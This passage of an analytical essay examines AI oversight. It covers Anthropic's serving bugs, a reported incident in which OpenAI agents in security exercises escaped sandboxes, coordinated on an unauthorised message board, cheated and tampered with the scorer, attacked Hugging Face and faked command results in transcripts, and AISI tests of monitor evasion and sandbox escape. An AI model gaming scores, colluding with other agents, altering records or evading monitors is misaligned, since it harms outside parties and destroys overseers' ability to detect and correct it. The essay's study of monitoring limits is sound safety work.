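On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among its servers, which caused many more requests to go to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Negative reports jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to it. Users disagreed about whether anything was wrong, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, while others saw nothing unusual. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

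These were what cloud engineers call gray failures, in which users notice a fault that monitoring does not detect. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, much as a heating controller can hide a weak heater by compensating for it. A test that marks only the final answer gives the same result whether the model made no mistakes or made two and corrected them.

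An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and it added the workaround. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on, so investigating it could make it disappear.

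Engineers also had limited access to the evidence because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when they can read users' conversations, particularly ones that users have not reported as feedback. The company decided to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their descriptions had helped isolate the bugs.

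### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. But METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had contacted one another on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

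Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026), an agent set up the board on 8 July after deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon found a general way to cheat on the exercises.

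The agents did not then stop, because they mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected that they had cheated. In their written reasoning, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could solve security exercises, but the agents were pursuing the score.

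OpenAI took some time to learn what its agents had done, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems and connected it with the security exercises. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI only then realised that the two incidents were one, 12 days after the message board appeared.

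OpenAI's first public account made the discovery sound more evenly shared. In that account, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on its side, and the two teams then made contact. This could all be true, but it omits that Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI recognised that its own agents were involved.

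Some of the necessary information was available before July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, states that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

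Some agents also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had deliberately made the record show a false result for a command. The cases the investigators saw were simple trials that a reader could easily notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the transcripts came from another source, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to alter it. Proposals to have a second AI read the full record of an agent's actions assume that the agent cannot change that record, and here that assumption seems to have held.

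According to Greenblatt, the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a transcript doctored to fool a program can also fool an operator who reads it.

Almost all the investigation's data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and how far the security breach had gone. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, using tokens worth roughly $400,000. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators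 noticed and corrected the summary, but they could not have checked every one.

### What developers' own monitoring finds

OpenAI's technical report argues that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable alarm but had not connected it, much like the owners of the Royal Majesty. But running a monitor on records already known to be bad measures only how many departures from intended behaviour it catches. It doesn't measure how many false alarms the monitor would have raised across OpenAI's other research. If there were too many, people would have stopped paying attention to it by July.

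CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the same models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Tests under those conditions are therefore a poor guide to how the models behave in research.

OpenAI said that it would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause is probably more important than the alert. OpenAI had missed some warning signs, but it had seen others and failed to act on them, and a faster alert does not help much in those cases.

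The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its security evaluations had acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming. In October, Anthropic published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, with examples of unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and in the company's own work.

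METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, roughly as happens in aviation. A log would also help show how common such incidents are. Dozens of incidents could mean that agents misbehave often, or that companies run a very large number of agents and look closely. To tell which, one would need to know how many runs the companies examined and how many they did not.

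### How users supervise agents

Ordinary users of coding agents oversee them more directly. They can have the agent ask for permission before each action, or let it work without asking and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic studied this choice in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records from Claude Code. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

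As people gain experience, they seem to stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. They have a good practical reason to do so, because if an agent takes 200 actions and a user spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take over half an hour, and most of the actions are harmless. A user who approves everything after a glance is not checking much anyway. But watching for trouble is the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people were bad at.

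The rise in interruptions might mean that experienced users notice more mistakes. They might also be attempting harder tasks, where the agent goes wrong more often, or interrupting to add something they forgot to mention. Like the pilots' surveys, these records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so they cannot be used to work out what share of mistakes users miss.

### Reading what a model writes as it reasons

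Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could tell why agents had joined the attack from the reasoning the agents had written down. Most advanced models write out such a chain of thought before they act. A developer can have another AI read it and raise an alarm, perhaps before the model acts.

OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The company was still optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it hard for them to hide a plan.

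By the end of 2026 both developers and governments were less confident. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that would make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning silently, as are models with certain design changes. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. Three months earlier, OpenAI had included more chain-of-thought monitoring in its plan for avoiding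 another Hugging Face incident.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute had warned of this in May, in a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for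 how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such an instruction.

In another of its tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent.

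These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45 per cent figure is the share of attempts that ended in an unnoticed escape, not the monitor's miss rate, because the other attempts include those in which the model failed to escape. Part of the rise may therefore come from models getting better at escaping rather than at avoiding detection. When an escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every one.

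AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend towards harder-to-monitor AI systems will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network security. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the reviewing AI has to rely more on the actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

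### Reading a model's internal activity

Operators could also monitor what happens inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a full account of the mechanisms in a neural network, but it now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

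Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, but Lindsey's team has had more success translating internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its systems in use, though the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

That caution fits the earlier experiments. Internal access helped AuditBench's auditing agent less than better questioning did, and the probe Wen and colleagues built did poorly on natural errors. Monitors in production do at least run on natural cases all the time, but a developer can count the cases a monitor missed only if another method finds them. For now, that method will often be checking the model's actions or written reasoning, so internal monitors are hardest to evaluate on the hidden thinking they are meant to reveal.

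### What European law asks of overseers

Developers have whole teams for this work, but under the European Union's AI Act, people who may have had no part in building a system must do something similar. Article 14 requires the makers of systems classed as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

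Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Researchers disagree about whether people can provide the oversight the law requires. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the functions these policies give them. He also thought that having an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, however, argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions.

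The two positions are closer than they sound, because Green's evidence is largely about people who lacked one or more of those things. Access to the facts is probably the hardest of them to provide. A nurse who sees one patient's risk score at a time could not have found the bias in the hospital algorithm, however alert she was, because it appeared only across many patients. Anthropic's engineers could not find the routing fault from single conversations either. To detect faults like these, an overseer needs aggregate data and an independent measure of the outcome.

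An overseer who sees single cases can still catch other errors, such as an application rejected because the system misread a date. High-risk systems of this sort also tend to produce decisions that a person has time to review, unlike an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. Knowing about automation bias may help overseers a little, though probably only in resisting wrong advice, as in the cockpit experiments.

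The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because pairs in the cockpit experiments, who worked as a crew, did no better than individuals. Two officers who examine the photographs without knowing each other's answer, or the computer's confidence in the match, may make different mistakes. If the second officer sees that the first has agreed with the computer, the second check may add very little.
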